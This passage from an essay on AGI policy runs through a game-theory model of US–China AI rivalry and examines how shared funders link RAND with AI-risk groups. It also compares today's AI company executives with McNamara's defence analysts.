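RAND has also returned to game theory. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) first models the American and Chinese pursuit of AGI as a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation gives both countries the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the chance to strike first, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

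A simple version with invented payoffs shows why the shared danger matters. The numbers are your country's payoffs, and the rival has the same choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 10 | 1 |
| **You sabotage** | 12 | 4 |

Sabotage pays better whatever the rival does. Now suppose that sabotage by either side makes both countries rush and hide their work, and that the added risk of disaster costs each of them 5 points on average. The three outcomes that involve sabotage fall from 12, 1 and 4 to 7, −4 and −1. If *p* is the chance that the rival will sabotage, the average payoffs are:

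- Holding back: 10(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 10 − 14*p*
- Sabotaging: 7(1 − *p*) − *p* = 7 − 8*p*

Holding back is now better if *p* is below one half. If the shared risk subtracts only 3 points, *p* has to be below one quarter, and if it subtracts 2 points or less, holding back is never better.

To use this model, a government needs to ask AI researchers how dangerous a rushed AI project is, though they disagree widely. It also needs to ask people who study the rival how likely an attack is. An official who relies on one group for both estimates will get a confident answer, but one of the estimates may be a guess.

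Officials therefore have reason to give more weight to a conclusion that people with different information have tried and failed to refute. The Air Staff's review gave the base study that support. Most AI-risk proposals have had public criticism, which justifies a hearing, but very few have been reviewed by people with access to both the military and the technical secrets.

### Patrons and donors

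RAND's early strategists depended mainly on the Air Force, which wanted to buy bombers and could cut their budget. That was bad for their independence, but the conflict of interest was obvious. A reader in 1960 knew to be careful when RAND's findings favoured the Air Force and could trust them somewhat more when they didn't.

The interests behind AI research are harder to allow for because they don't all favor the same conclusion. A company may benefit from fear of China, which gives it an argument against being slowed down, or from strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Philanthropic donors mostly have no product to sell, but they can still bias a field without asking anyone to change a conclusion. They tend to support people who already think AI could be catastrophic, so a researcher who decided that the danger was small might struggle to get the next grant.

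The professionals who criticise AI-risk strategists now share some funders with them. RAND pays for its work on the geopolitics of AGI partly with gifts made or recommended by Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Jaan Tallinn and others. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both distribute the Moskovitz and Tuna fortune, which also helped start Hendrycks's centre. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a major backer of the fund that supports Kokotajlo's non-profit. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, much as its first contract promised the Air Force objective analyses.

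The shared funding makes agreement between RAND and the AI-risk groups weaker evidence than it looks, especially agreement that AGI deserves so much attention. But it hasn't produced agreement about strategy. Kreps and Brundage reached nearly opposite conclusions about speed in a volume from the programme these donors support, and Mueller, who also contributed, had helped write RAND's attack on MAIM. The funding is a good reason to look for critics elsewhere too, but it doesn't justify dismissing the critics at RAND.

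Advisers' interests matter less when they only advise. Time described Enthoven's job as preparing McNamara's shopping list, which meant comparing the costs and performance of weapons and offering alternatives from which McNamara chose. In a letter in American Heritage's *Military Vs. Civilian* (2024), a colonel didn't accept that the line between advising and deciding was so clear. He wrote that most of the military staff at first supported the Whiz Kids' goals and methods, but that after about a year the analysts found it too hard to win savings from Congress and chose to "usurp the roles of generals and admirals".

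Enthoven replied that his office had nothing to do with choosing targets in Vietnam. He said President Johnson, the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs had handled those orders, and he thought most officers would agree that such decisions belonged to the president. Even on the colonel's account, the analysts had power only because McNamara gave it to them, and he could overrule them. AI company executives who decide which organisations may use a dangerous model have no such superior in government, unless Congress creates one.
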